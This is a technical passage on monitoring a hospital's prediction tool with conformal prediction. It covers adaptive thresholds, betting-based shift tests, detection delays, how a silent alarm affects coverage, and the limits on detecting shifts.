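Conformal prediction has its own way of adapting, adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. In the form that *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives, the system adjusts its nominal miss rate after every outcome. A miss lowers the rate, which enlarges later sets, and a covered case raises it. A simpler version moves the threshold directly:

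q ← q + η(e − α).

Here q is the threshold, α is the target miss rate and η is a step size. The value of e is 1 if the new score exceeds q (a miss) and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.10 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a covered case lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one case in ten is a miss.

To see what this guarantees, rearrange the update as e − α = (new q − old q)/η and add it up over T cases. All the intermediate thresholds cancel, which leaves

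number of misses − αT = (final q − initial q)/η.

The hospital's risk tool gives scores between 0 and 1, so its threshold stays within a range of width 1.05. The number of misses in T outcomes is therefore within 1.05/0.05 = 21 of αT. After 1,000 outcomes, the observed miss rate is within 2.1 percentage points of 10%, however the patient population changes. The long-run miss rate therefore cannot show that nothing has changed.

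Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, uses the same sum to work out how much evidence a change can leave behind. Suppose the hospital also predicts length of stay, with a score equal to the number of days by which the real stay exceeds the prediction. A change then raises every score by d = 1 day, and the threshold has to rise by one day to bring the miss rate back to 10%. Each extra miss, in place of a covered case, leaves the threshold higher by 0.045 + 0.005 = 0.05, which is η. The total number of extra misses is therefore

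d/η = 1/0.05 = 20.

After that, the miss rate returns to 10% and no longer shows the change, however long the change lasts. Atarmla proves that with independent noise the total settles within one miss of d/η, and equals d/η if d is a multiple of η. In 50 simulated runs with d = 1, the total was 20 every time.

Twenty extra misses may not be enough to trigger an alarm. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one day, a fixed threshold would keep missing 39% of patients after the change. With the moving threshold, by a rough calculation, 16 of the 20 extra misses come within about 140 outcomes and the rest come slowly. The miss test from the previous section can then fail to detect the change, given an allowance of 12% and a bet aimed at a miss rate of 20%. If the change comes on the first day of monitoring, the wealth typically peaks at about 150, above the alarm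 level of 100. If it comes after a single ordinary day, the wealth peaks at about 5, and the alarm usually never sounds.

A gradual change can leave even less of a signal at any one time. If the scores rise by c per case, the threshold must also rise by c per case, which requires the miss rate to exceed α by c/η. With c = 0.001 days, the miss rate is 10% + 2% = 12%, which is the hospital's allowance. At 100 outcomes a day, the scores rise by ten days over 100 days while the miss rate stays at 12%. The threshold can keep up until c reaches η(1 − α), here 0.045 days per case, when the miss rate climbs to 100%.

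How fast a fault grows therefore matters more for detection than how large it is. Atarmla ran a detector on the miss rate over windows of 400 cases. The detector caught a fault of 4 standard deviations in all 40 runs when the fault grew fast enough to add 3.5 percentage points to the miss rate. It caught a fault four times as large in only 12% of runs when the fault grew more slowly and added 1.6 points.

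Prediction sets with a moving threshold can keep their long-run coverage through these changes, but they become less precise for patients. The loss of precision shows up in the threshold and in the size of the sets. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026), adaptive intervals for the performance of an AI coding tool widened by 35% within six hours of a new release, then narrowed again over two days. A hospital that uses a moving threshold should track the threshold as well as the misses.

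The shift test should also use narrower limits for the miss rate, because the threshold's corrections make misses more regular than independent events would be. In Atarmla's simulations, the miss rate over 800 cases had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, while the usual formula for independent cases gives 1.1. A test with limits based on the 0.4-point figure caught every drift that added 1.2 points to the miss rate, while one based on the usual formula caught none. Neither raised a false alarm. These results are exact or nearly so for the direct update, and approximate for the original form of adaptive conformal inference.

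### Faults that look like tolerated drift

A better test cannot always recover the lost evidence. Suppose the hospital wants its monitor to ignore a certain class of drifts, such as slow changes in the mix of patients. For every drift in the class, the probability of an alarm must be at most δ. Let u and v be two drifts in the class, and suppose a fault changes the scores by exactly u − v. If the fault occurs during drift v, the total change is

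v + (u − v) = u.

The scores then have the same distribution as under the harmless drift u. Any test can therefore raise an alarm with probability at most δ, regardless of its betting strategy or the amount of data. Atarmla calls the faults that match a harmless drift in this way the blind set.

For example, suppose the monitor must tolerate drifts of up to 0.001 days per case in either direction. A fault that raises scores by 0.002 days per case can go undetected if a changing patient mix lowers them by 0.001, because the net rise of 0.001 is within the tolerance. A fault of 0.001 or less can go undetected without such an offset, because it looks like a tolerated drift. The theorem describes the worst case, so a test may still detect the faster fault when no drift offsets it. Extra data, such as regular measurements of a reference object on a scanner, could also help distinguish a fault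 from a tolerated drift.

The moving threshold creates a tolerance of this kind even if nobody chose one. With η = 0.05, accepting a miss rate of up to 12% means accepting upward drifts of up to 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 per case. A larger η restores coverage sooner after a sudden change but also lets faster drifts pass.

### Replays and a frozen copy

The hospital can use recorded cases to check for these problems before anyone relies on the alarm. Suppose it has 3,000 settled cases from a trial period, besides the 999 from calibration. It can pool and shuffle all of these cases, calibrate on the first 999 and feed in the rest as if they were new, making every update the live system would make. If it does this 1,000 times, a test with δ = 0.01 should raise an alarm in at most about ten replays, give or take three. Twenty or more would point to a fault in the software or the learning. Each replay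 needs a fresh calibration set because the false-alarm bound may hold only on average over such sets. Han and colleagues ran a similar check on their simulated data. The system raised alarms in all 60 shuffled runs with learning switched on, and in one run with the adapter's settings held fixed.

Shuffling destroys any pattern in time, so a system can pass this check and still fail in use. The hospital should also replay cases in their original order, from a period when clinicians are confident that nothing relevant changed. If the alarm sounds on this replay but not on shuffled data, either something did change or the order of the cases matters. For instance, staff may settle the easy cases first each day, so scores rise through every batch. Shuffling the cases within each batch before testing removes that pattern. Silence over one such period is weaker evidence, because it is only one trial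 of an alarm that should almost never sound.

If labels overlap, the simplest repair is to test fewer forecasts, which for the seven-day bed forecast means one a week. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) uses a method that keeps them all. It splits the forecasts into seven series, one for each weekday, and runs a separate wealth process on each. The alarm sounds when the average of the seven processes' highest values so far passes 2.72 × ln(7)/δ. With δ = 0.01 that is about 529, instead of the usual 100. Each series must still be a fair game on its own, so the method does not help with patterns that last longer than a week.

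A system that learns during use also needs a frozen copy of the original model and threshold, which processes the same cases without affecting care. The hospital can run the shift test on the copy's scores and a miss test on the live system. An alarm from the copy alone suggests that the data have changed and the live system may have adapted. An alarm from the miss test means that patients are getting prediction sets that miss the correct answer too often. Before launch, the hospital can add an artificial jump and a slow drift to recorded scores and see which test responds. When Han and colleagues monitored frozen models in live runs, the detector raised an alarm after the change in 43 of 45 runs, typically within about 500 steps. It also raised false alarms in 8 of 45 runs without a change, so the shift test on the frozen copy's scores needs to pass the same checks on recorded data.

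## Coverage during silence when nothing has shifted

The gate is a selection rule, because the hospital relies on a prediction set only if the alarm has been silent. Selection can lower coverage even when the data have not shifted. Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025), in *Online selective conformal inference*, give the example of a classifier with two possible answers, whose users look only at prediction sets that contain a single answer. A set with both answers always includes the correct one, so every miss is in a single-answer set. If the overall miss rate is 10% and half of the sets contain one answer, the miss rate among those is 20%.

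Silence is a far milder selection than this, as long as exchangeability holds, because it keeps nearly every case.

### A bound for any test

A miss during silence is still a miss, so

P(miss and silent) ≤ P(miss) ≤ α.

If the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, the alarm is silent before case t with probability at least 1 − δ. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

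P(miss given silent) ≤ α/(1 − δ).

With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.105. For the hospital, with δ = 0.01, it is 0.101. If the hospital ranks against its original 999 scores and uses the penalised bet, the total false-alarm risk is about 2% and the bound is 0.102. The same division explains the loss of coverage in the two-answer example, where selection keeps only half of the cases, which gives 0.10/0.5 = 0.20.

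The argument works for any betting strategy, even if the test shares data with the prediction sets. However, α and δ must average over the same things, including the draw of the calibration set. The miss probability during silence is also at least 0.09/0.99, or about 9.1%, because the hospital's overall miss probability is exactly 10% and the alarm can remove at most one percentage point of it.

### When silence has no effect at all

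Suppose the hospital adds every settled case to the reference and uses this growing reference for both the prediction sets and the test. The set for case t contains every answer whose conformal p-value is below 0.9, so it misses when the true answer's p-value is 0.9 or more. Whether the test is silent before case t depends only on the earlier p-values. Under exchangeability, the new p-value is uniform and independent of the earlier ones, so the probability of a miss given silence is exactly 10%, whatever δ is.

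*Betting on Moments* gives this independence as the fundamental theorem of conformal prediction. A small example with one calibration score, two new patients and no ties shows why it holds. The three scores can arrive in six orders, all equally likely. The first patient's score ranks first or second among the two scores so far, and the second patient's score ranks first, second or third among all three. Each of the six combinations of ranks comes from exactly one order, so the second patient's rank is equally likely to be first, second or third, whatever the first patient's rank was. The same counting works for any number of cases, and the random number U spreads each rank evenly over its share of the interval from 0 to 1.

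If staff also close the gate when the raw records look odd, the exact result no longer applies, but the general bound still holds as long as δ includes the chance that staff close the gate when nothing has shifted.

Daily batches do not change the coverage. Each morning, the reference contains all cases up to the previous evening, and exchangeability makes the day's 37th patient interchangeable with its first. Given that the test is silent that morning, each of the day's 100 patients has the same 10% miss probability. Leaving out the random smoothing makes the prediction sets slightly larger, so it cannot raise this probability.

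### What earlier misses reveal about a fixed threshold

The hospital in the running example keeps its threshold fixed, so an unusually high number of earlier misses suggests that the threshold is too low and the next patient's risk of a miss is above 10%.

Exchangeability is enough to work out that risk exactly. The n calibration scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. Suppose t − 1 new patients have settled outcomes, and Nⱼ of their scores fell into gap j. All n + t − 1 scores together divide the line into n + t smaller gaps, and the next score is equally likely to fall into any of these, regardless of the order of the earlier scores. The Nⱼ new scores in gap j cut it into Nⱼ + 1 pieces. Therefore

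P(next score falls into gap j, given the earlier ranks) = (1 + Nⱼ)/(n + t).

Kuang and Xia prove this law another way for independent, identically distributed data. They treat the gap lengths as unknown and update the distribution of those lengths after each new rank.

A miss is a score above the k-th smallest calibration score, which means that it falls into one of the top n + 1 − k gaps. Let K be the number of misses among the t − 1 earlier patients. Adding up the probabilities for the top gaps gives

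P(next case is a miss, given the earlier ranks) = (n + 1 − k + K)/(n + t).

Only the number of earlier misses matters, not their timing. If we repaint the Pólya urn's 1,000 colours as two, *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* confirms that the result is still a Pólya urn. For the hospital, this urn starts with 100 balls for a miss and 900 for a covered case.

Take the hospital after 1,000 settled outcomes, so that t = 1,001 and the denominator is 999 + 1,001 = 2,000.

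| Misses so far (K) | Probability that the next case is a miss |
|---|---|
| 80 | (100 + 80)/2,000 = 0.09 |
| 100 | (100 + 100)/2,000 = 0.10 |
| 120 | (100 + 120)/2,000 = 0.11 |

The formula is a weighted average of the promised 10% miss rate and the observed miss rate. The promised rate has weight 1,000 and the observed rate has weight t − 1, so here the weights are equal. After 10,000 outcomes, the observed rate would have ten times the weight of the promised rate.

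None of these three counts would be surprising. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) gives the exact distribution of coverage over a finite batch of future cases. For the hospital's first 1,000 patients, K has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 13, compared with 9.5 if the threshold's true miss rate were exactly 10%. A miss test with an allowance of 12% would usually stay silent at K = 120. The next patient would then have an 11% chance of a miss, even though the alarm was silent and nothing had shifted.

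This does not contradict the 10.1% bound, which averages over all silent histories, including those with 80 misses. Humbert and colleagues use a stricter criterion, the probability of an error given selection and everything observed so far, because a good average can hide high error probabilities at particular times. A hospital that counts its misses can use that count instead of relying on the average alone.

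### Which histories the alarm removes

Averaging the miss formula over the silent histories gives, for the hospital,

P(miss given silent) = (100 + average K among silent histories)/(999 + t).

Over all histories, the miss count K averages 10% of t − 1, and at that value the formula gives a miss probability of exactly 10%. The miss probability during silence is therefore below 10% if silent histories contain fewer misses than average, and above 10% if they contain more.

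With a miss test that uses a fixed positive bet, silence lowers the chance of a miss. Each additional miss increases the wealth from then on, so an alarm is more likely at hospitals with a higher true miss rate. The hospitals where the test stays silent have a lower true miss rate on average, and their next patient has at most a 10% chance of a miss. The same holds if the bettor divides the capital among several fixed bets. It can fail if the bettor adjusts the bet to past outcomes, because an extra miss might then lead to a smaller bet just before a run of misses.

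The effect is reversed for a score bettor with ε = −1, which gains when scores are low. It is most likely to raise a false alarm where the calibration cases happened to be hard and the threshold is too high. Those hospitals miss fewer than 10% of patients, so once they are removed, the remaining hospitals have a miss rate slightly above 10%.

A two-sided test such as the Simple Jumper can remove both kinds of history. If it removes them about equally, the miss probability stays near 10%. If it reacts more strongly to low scores, the silent hospitals can have a slightly higher miss probability than average. So a two-sided test does not guarantee a miss probability of at most 10%, though the α/(1 − δ) bound still holds.

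These differences are tiny when the false-alarm probability is 1%. If cases are independent and identically distributed, the next patient is independent of the test's history once the calibration set is fixed, so silence can affect the miss probability only by favouring some calibration sets over others. By a rough calculation, if the alarm removed exactly the 1% of calibration sets with the lowest true miss rates, the rest would average 10.02%, and if it removed the 1% with the highest, they would average 9.97%. By comparison, the true miss rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of almost one percentage point. Silence does very little to screen out unlucky calibration sets, because such a rare alarm removes few of the hospitals that have them.

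### Looking back over silent logs

So far, silence has meant that the alarm had not sounded before case t. An audit that also requires silence after case t can overstate coverage, and so can a regulator who collects logs from many hospitals and keeps only those in which the alarm never sounded.

The error can be large for a single case. Suppose a bettor with ε = 1 and a growing reference has a wealth of 70 just before a patient's outcome arrives, and the patient's set has a 10% chance of missing. The alarm sounds if the wealth reaches 100, which requires a p-value of at least about 0.929. A miss therefore leaves the log silent only if the p-value is between 0.9 and 0.929. Among logs still silent after this patient, the patient's miss rate is about 3%, compared with 10% among all logs in that position.

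When nothing has shifted, few logs ever reach a wealth of 70, so the average error is much smaller. The general bound and its lower limit also apply to logs that never raised an alarm, because their derivation did not depend on when the silence occurred. With δ = 0.01, the regulator's figure for any case lies between about 9.1% and 10.1%. The regulator can remove the bias by counting every case the gate let through, including those in logs that later raised an alarm.

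The regulator should also pool the cases instead of averaging the miss rates of separate logs. In an extreme example, a gate with a growing reference closes after the first miss. Each log contains one miss among an average of ten trusted cases, so the pooled miss rate is 10%. But a log that ends after its first patient has a miss rate of 100%, and the simple average over logs is about 26%. The gap is small with the hospital's alarm because at most one log in a hundred ends in a false alarm.

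Statisticians call the expected miss rate among a log's selected cases the false coverage rate. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules*, prove a bound on this rate for their method. The bound requires that, given the selections so far, later selections are independent of whether the current set covers the true answer. A gate normally violates this condition because a miss today makes the gate more likely to close tomorrow.

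### Selection rules that depend on order

Selective conformal inference deals with prediction sets that people request only for certain cases, such as patients who appear to be at high risk. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the standard remedy of calibrating on past cases that the same rule would have selected. The proof needs a symmetric rule, one that selects the same cases however the data are ordered. Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) give a short version in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*. Reordering the selected cases among themselves changes neither the probability of the data nor the selection, so the selected cases are exchangeable, and a new selected case is equally likely to take any rank among them.

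The same p-values can close the gate or leave it open, depending on their order. Suppose twelve patients have p-values close to 1 and twelve have p-values close to 0. If the high values come first, a bettor with ε = 1 reaches a wealth of about 130, which sets off the alarm and closes the gate. If high and low values alternate, the wealth never exceeds 1.5 and the gate stays open.

This type of dependence has caused errors in published work. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (Sale and Ramdas, 2025) studies rules that depend on earlier selection decisions and shows that a previously published method lacks its claimed coverage guarantee. Sale and Ramdas's own method calibrates only on cases that would have received the same decision as the new case at every earlier step. It restored coverage in their simulation, but about 18% of its prediction intervals were infinitely long because too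 few cases qualified. It also does not apply to a gate, because a gate depends on past outcomes as well as past decisions.

Zheng and Jin solve the problem for any selection rule, including a gate, by reordering the whole dataset.

1. Take one possible outcome for the new patient and assume that it is true.
2. Shuffle the calibration cases, the earlier patients and the new patient many times.
3. Rerun the calibration and the test on each shuffled sequence, and keep those in which the gate is open for whoever comes last.
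4. Add the original sequence, and compare the new patient's score with the last score in every sequence kept.
5. Include the outcome in the prediction set if more than 10% of these last scores are at least as high as the new patient's.
6. Repeat for the other two outcomes.

Under exchangeability, the resulting set contains the true answer with probability at least 90% given that the gate is open, however many shuffles the hospital uses. Zheng and Jin tested the method on predictions of how strongly drugs bind to their targets, with a coverage goal of 60%. With one selection rule that became stricter as it selected more drugs, the coverage of standard conformal prediction stayed well below the goal, while the coverage of their method stayed close to it or slightly above.

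The hospital would gain little from this computation. The drug-selection rule used the predicted binding strength of the current drug, which can be closely related to the size of the error, but the hospital's gate doesn't use the current patient's data. If nothing has shifted, on average at least 99% of the shuffled sequences would leave the gate open, so the comparison would hardly change.

### Estimates that depend on a passed check

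Economists face a similar problem when they estimate a policy's effect. A common method compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one, and assumes that both would have followed the same trend without the policy. Researchers check whether the trends matched before the policy, and may report a confidence interval only if they did.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2024) prove in *Under the null of valid specification, pre-tests cannot make post-test inference liberal* that this practice does not reduce coverage in large samples if the assumption holds. Given a passed check, a 95% interval contains the true effect with probability at least 95%, however strongly the check and the estimate are correlated. The check must treat a deviation and its mirror image alike, which is a different kind of symmetry from that of a selection rule. The set of passing results must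 also be convex, so that any result between two passing results passes too.

The proof rests on the Gaussian correlation inequality. If E and F are convex sets, symmetric around zero, and the errors follow a normal distribution centred at zero, then

P(E and F) ≥ P(E) × P(F).

Let E be the event that the interval contains the true effect, and F the event that the check passes. Dividing P(E and F) ≥ P(E)P(F) by P(F) gives P(E given F) ≥ P(E). Intuitively, a passed check means its random error was small, so any correlated error in the estimate was probably small too.

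An asymmetric check can reduce coverage. Suppose a one-sided 95% interval fails only when the estimate is much too low, and the check passes only when the estimate is below the true value. The half of cases that pass then contain all the failures, so coverage among them drops from 95% to 90%. The score bettor with ε = −1 lowers the hospital's coverage in the same way, though much less, by removing the histories in which the threshold was too high.

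The theorem does not apply directly to the gate, because it concerns a fixed quantity and a check with a normal limiting distribution, whereas the gate concerns the next patient and a whole path of wealth. The exact result for a growing reference has closer counterparts. In *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025), the check becomes independent of the original data in large samples when the assumption holds, so passing it does not distort later inference. *Integrating Diagnostic Checks into Estimation* (Sarfati and Vilfort, 2026) subtracts from the estimate the part that the check's result predicts. In large samples, the corrected estimate has the same distribution whether or not researchers wait for the check to pass, and is at least as precise as the original. The hospital can also put the number of misses from its monitoring into the miss formula, instead of recording only that the alarm stayed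 silent.

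## How much shift a silent test can miss

When the data have not shifted, the miss rate stays close to 10% while the test is silent. But every test stays silent for some time after a shift, possibly months if the shift is small. The test's power, meaning the probability that it raises an alarm once the data have changed, therefore matters, as does the number of patients whose predictions rely on the calibration before the alarm.

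### Small shifts cost the most misses

Suppose the true miss rate jumps to q on the first day of monitoring, and the miss test happens to aim its bet at exactly that rate. A miss then multiplies the wealth by q/b and a covered case multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − b), where b is the allowance. The logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

KL = q ln(q/b) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − b))

per outcome. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart. The alarm sounds when the logarithm reaches ln(1/δ), so the detection delay is about

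ln(1/δ) / KL.

With b = 0.10 and δ = 0.01, a doubling of the miss rate to 0.20 gives a KL of 0.0444 and a delay of 4.61/0.0444, or about 104 outcomes. A rise to 0.12 takes about 2,190 outcomes to detect, and a rise to 0.11 takes about 8,500, which is almost three months at the hospital's pace. A better bet would not shorten these delays, because no test that uses only the misses, keeps the same δ and is certain to detect the rise eventually has a shorter average delay than this formula gives.

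Multiplying each delay by the excess miss rate gives the extra misses before the alarm, which are about 10 for the doubling, 44 for the rise to 12%, and 85 for the rise to 11%. For small shifts, KL is roughly proportional to the square of the excess, so halving the excess roughly quadruples the delay and doubles the extra misses. A hospital that counts total harm should therefore worry more about the small shift, even though each patient is worse off under the large one.

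Individual delays vary a lot around these averages. By a rough calculation, about one test in ten is still silent 200 outcomes after the miss rate doubles. After ten days at a miss rate of 12%, about five tests in six are still silent, compared with at least 99 in 100 if the rate had stayed at 10%.

### What the allowance hides

The hospital has to allow for a miss rate above 0.10 in case its calibration set was unlucky, and a limit of 0.123 covers 99% of correctly calibrated hospitals. The table shows the delays and the extra misses, meaning those above the 10% target, that result from this allowance. The delays are calculated for a bet tuned to the right miss rate.

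| Miss rate after the shift | Delay with b = 0.10 | Extra misses | Delay with b = 0.123 | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 8,500 | 85 | Probably no alarm | No limit |
| 12% | 2,190 | 44 | Probably no alarm | No limit |
| 13% | 1,000 | 30 | 20,600 | 620 |
| 15% | 380 | 19 | 1,440 | 72 |
| 20% | 104 | 10 | 194 | 19 |

A rise to 12% now lies within the allowance, so by design the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 1%. Rates just above the allowance are nearly as hard to detect. At 13%, the test takes about seven months to raise an alarm, and in that time some 620 extra patients get a set that misses. But if the miss rate doubles, the allowance delays the alarm by less than a day.

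Other tests of harm have the same blind zone. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the operator tolerated a rise of 5 percentage points in the error rate. Uncertainty about the original error rate, which they estimated from 1,000 cases, added another 2.5 points to the threshold for detection. Their test therefore could not reliably detect a rise of 7 points, even though they defined a rise of that size as harmful.

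### A ceiling that waiting cannot lift

Kuang and Xia prove that a test may never detect a shift, however long it runs, if the calibration set is finite and the false-alarm bound has to hold for every possible distribution of the data.

Suppose one hospital's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 at calibration but μ from the first deployed case onwards. At a second hospital, the mean was already μ at calibration and stays there. Nothing has shifted at the second hospital, so its alarm may sound with probability at most δ. However long deployment lasts, the deployed scores follow the same distribution at both hospitals, which differ only in their n calibration scores.

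The whole monitoring procedure, however long it runs, therefore amounts to a test of whether n scores have mean 0 or mean μ. The most powerful such test looks at their average, which has a standard deviation of 1/√n. For positive μ, it decides in favour of mean 0 when the average is below μ − Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)/√n, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. When the mean really is 0, this happens with probability

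Φ(√n |μ| − Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)),

and no distribution-free shift test can have more power than that.

With n = 50, μ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the ceiling is Φ(1.41 − 1.64), or about 0.41, so even with unlimited outcomes the test will stay silent at more than half of the hospitals with this shift. If the threshold is exactly at the 90th percentile of the original scores, the shift raises the miss rate from 10% to about 14%.

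The running example has 999 calibration cases and δ = 0.01. The ceiling is 0.80 for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, which raises the miss rate to about 11.9%, and 0.23 for a shift of 0.05 standard deviations.

Cases that arrive before the shift raise the ceiling, because they come from the original distribution and the test can use them for comparison. If ν outcomes precede the shift, the same argument applies with n + ν in place of n. In the small example, 200 such outcomes raise the ceiling from 0.41 to 0.94, and in the running example, 1,000 raise it from 0.80 to 0.98. The worst case is a shift between calibration and launch, as when the hospital calibrated the tool on records from a different site.

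A miss test with b = 0.10 would be certain to detect a lasting rise to 12% eventually. It seems to exceed the ceiling only because it doesn't account for random variation in the calibration sample, and it would also raise an alarm at many hospitals where nothing has shifted. The allowance for this variation removes most of those false alarms, but also the power to detect small shifts.

A regulator might want a stricter guarantee, with a false-alarm probability of at most δ for the hospital's own calibration set rather than on average over sets. Kuang and Xia show that a test meeting this requirement for every distribution is useless, because its probability of raising an alarm is at most δ under any shift.

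This is because, for any shifted distribution Q, we can construct a second distribution that nearly always draws from Q but very occasionally repeats one of the hospital's 999 scores. The second distribution could, with tiny but positive probability, have produced the hospital's exact calibration set. In that case nothing has shifted, so the demand applies and the alarm may sound with probability at most δ. But a stream from the second distribution is practically indistinguishable from a stream from Q, and becomes more so as the repeats become rarer, so the same limit must hold for Q.

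A usable test has to settle for a bound that holds on average over calibration sets, or for most of them.

### Shifted cases in the reference

The limits so far apply to any test, however well designed, but many tests in use perform much worse than these limits allow. One cause is that shifted cases enter a growing reference set, a problem Shaer and colleagues call test-time contamination.

The size of the effect follows from a simple average. A shifted score tends to outrank the original scores, but against other shifted scores it is equally likely to rank higher or lower. If shifted scores have an average p-value of 0.5 + Δ against the n original ones, then after s shifted cases the average is about

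0.5 + Δ × n/(n + s).

The slower recoveries raise the average p-value to about 0.57. If they begin at launch and the reference grows, the average falls to about 0.53 after 1,000 outcomes and to 0.51 after 9,000. By a rough calculation, a bettor with ε = 1 then typically needs about 270 outcomes to raise the alarm, compared with 180 when the p-values are computed against the original scores alone. After about 560 outcomes, the bettor's wealth typically starts to fall, and an alarm that has not yet sounded becomes less likely.

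Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a two-class problem in which the share of one class jumped from 25% to 75%, which lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. They ran a conformal test martingale 50 times with no data from before the jump, and it inevitably failed to detect the change because the shifted cases were exchangeable among themselves. With 100 earlier cases as a reference, only a small fraction of the 50 runs raised an alarm. The martingale consistently detected only sharp changes. When the share changed in small steps, its wealth behaved much the same whether the drift was harmful or harmless.

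This is a hard setting for the test because shifted cases soon outnumber the 100 that came before them. Contamination matters much less when a shift comes late, because by then the reference contains thousands of ordinary scores.

A fixed reference keeps out scores that arrive after a shift. Shaer and colleagues introduced a change at step 300 of a simulated stream and tracked the average of ten successive p-values. The average jumped and then fell back towards 0.5 with a growing reference, but stayed high with a fixed one. Their test, the conditional conformal test martingale, uses the fixed reference.

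The tax creates its own blind zone, which for the hospital covers average p-values within about 0.05 of 0.5. Slower recoveries move the average less than 0.02 outside that zone, so by a rough calculation even the best constant bet would need about 2,900 outcomes, or a month's worth, to raise the alarm.

Kuang and Xia's alternative, a predictive rank martingale, avoids the penalty by betting at exact odds. With a well-chosen bet, it would need a little over 200 outcomes for the slower recoveries. Its signal also fades, by nearly the same factor n/(n + s), even though the reference stays fixed. If the first thousand patients tend to rank high, the calibration scores may have been low by chance, so the odds already give the next patient a higher chance of ranking high. Any test within the power ceiling has to discount such evidence at some point.

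Kuang and Xia simulated shifts of one standard deviation at launch, with 1,000 reference scores, and counted the outcomes each test needed to detect 80% of them. Their test needed 24, the taxed test 30, and a standard test with a growing reference 37, so the choice of test hardly matters for a shift this large.

It matters a great deal when the reference is small. They also monitored an image classifier's uncertainty on heavily corrupted photographs, with only 20 clean photographs as a reference. Their test reached 80% detection after 28 images and the growing reference after 176, but the taxed test had not reached it after 5,000. With 50 clean photographs, their test needed 20 images, the growing reference 40 and the taxed test 94.

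Anyone who uses the taxed test should also check for tied scores. Kuang and Xia ran the published software on data where every score was 0 or 1 with equal probability and nothing shifted. It raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs because it does not break ties at random. The hospital's risk tool gives many patients identical probabilities, so its scores would cause the same problem.

### Wealth lost in quiet periods

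Like the miss test, a score test loses wealth in long uneventful periods and then raises its alarm late. Eliades and Papadopoulos (2021), in *A Betting Function for addressing Concept Drift with Conformal Martingales*, report that they first tried keeping the wealth from falling below a small floor. That invalidated the false-alarm bound, because it adds wealth that was not won by betting.

The replacement uses a second, cautious bettor who bets only when the first bettor's wealth has risen by more than a set factor from its lowest point in a recent period. This is valid because the decision to bet depends only on past p-values. Someone still has to choose the factor and the length of the period.

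Shaer and colleagues similarly set small bets to zero and place no bets during a warm-up period. Liu and colleagues object that good settings depend on the length of the quiet period, which nobody knows in advance. They prove that if a bettor never changes the bet, and the bet loses money during the quiet period, the expected delay grows at least in proportion to the length of that period.

With an allowance of 12% and a bet aimed at 20%, the hospital's miss test loses so much wealth over a quiet year of 36,500 outcomes that it would then need about 490 days to detect a doubling of the miss rate.

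Liu and colleagues avoid the loss as Farran does, by setting aside capital for a new bettor at every case. Each new bettor spreads its capital over every possible constant bet, so that it soon does almost as well as the best one, with no settings to tune. The bettor who starts at case s receives the share

ln 2 × (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)).

These shares also add up to 1, but they shrink only slightly faster than 1/s. After t₀ quiet outcomes, the new bettor must gain about ln t₀ + 2 ln ln t₀ in log-wealth to make up for its small stake, in addition to the ln(1/δ) required in every test.

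After a quiet year, these shares cut the delay of the hospital's miss test from 490 days to about eight. Farran's faster-shrinking shares, 1/(s(s + 1)), give about ten days. Since outcomes arrive in daily batches, the hospital can also start one bettor each morning instead of one per patient. It then has far fewer bettors to fund, and the delay with the slower-shrinking shares drops to about six days.

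Liu and colleagues simulated a shift of one standard deviation in the scores. The taxed test with its original bets took a median of 24 outcomes to detect the shift when it came at once, and 216 when it came after 4,000 quiet outcomes. After that quiet period, it needed 245 outcomes to detect 90% of the shifts, while the restarting bettors needed 72. The original test was also slower on real photographs. After 8,000 clean images, the restarting bettors detected 82% of corruptions within 100 images, while the original test detected none within that limit.

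Even with exact odds, a test can take longer to detect a shift that follows a longer quiet period. Kuang and Xia's test needed 27 outcomes to detect 80% of two-standard-deviation shifts that came after about 200 quiet outcomes, and 113 when they came after about 4,000. Because the odds are fair for any bet chosen from past ranks, an operator could fund restarting bettors at those odds, keeping the odds exact while detecting late shifts faster.

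Some growth in the detection delay with ln t₀ is unavoidable. Divide a long future into m equal windows. The probability of a false alarm over all of them is at most δ, so in at least one window it is at most δ/m. Detecting a shift at the start of that window within this limit takes about ln(m/δ) of evidence instead of ln(1/δ). Liu and colleagues turn this argument into a lower bound on the expected delay, which holds even for a detector that knows both the old and the new distribution. Detectors that control only the average time to a false alarm avoid this growth.

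### Changes that leave the average alone

The bets described so far for scores, 1 + ε(p − 0.5), gain only if the average p-value moves away from 0.5. Suppose the scores spread out in both directions, so that the model is more often very right and more often very wrong. High and low p-values both become more common, and the average stays the same. If the average p-value remains 0.5 whatever the earlier p-values were, the game is still fair after the shift, and Ville's inequality still limits the probability of an alarm to δ. The Simple Jumper cannot detect this shift either, because all its accounts use bets of this form.

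Kuang and Xia ran experiments with 1,000 normally distributed reference scores. In one experiment, the standard deviation rose from 1 to 1.5 at launch. In two others, the new distribution kept its centre and standard deviation but had heavier tails. After 1,000 outcomes, all the tests that bet on the average p-value, including their own, had almost never detected the shift.

If the threshold is at the 90th percentile of the original scores, the first of these changes, the wider spread, raises the miss rate from 10% to almost 20%. A miss test would typically detect this within two days, while the score test might never detect it.

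The remedy is to bet on the distance from the middle. Kuang and Xia replace p − 0.5 with

|2p − 1| − 0.5,

which is positive for p-values near 0 or 1 and negative for those near 0.5. With this bet, the test detected nearly all three changes within 1,000 outcomes.

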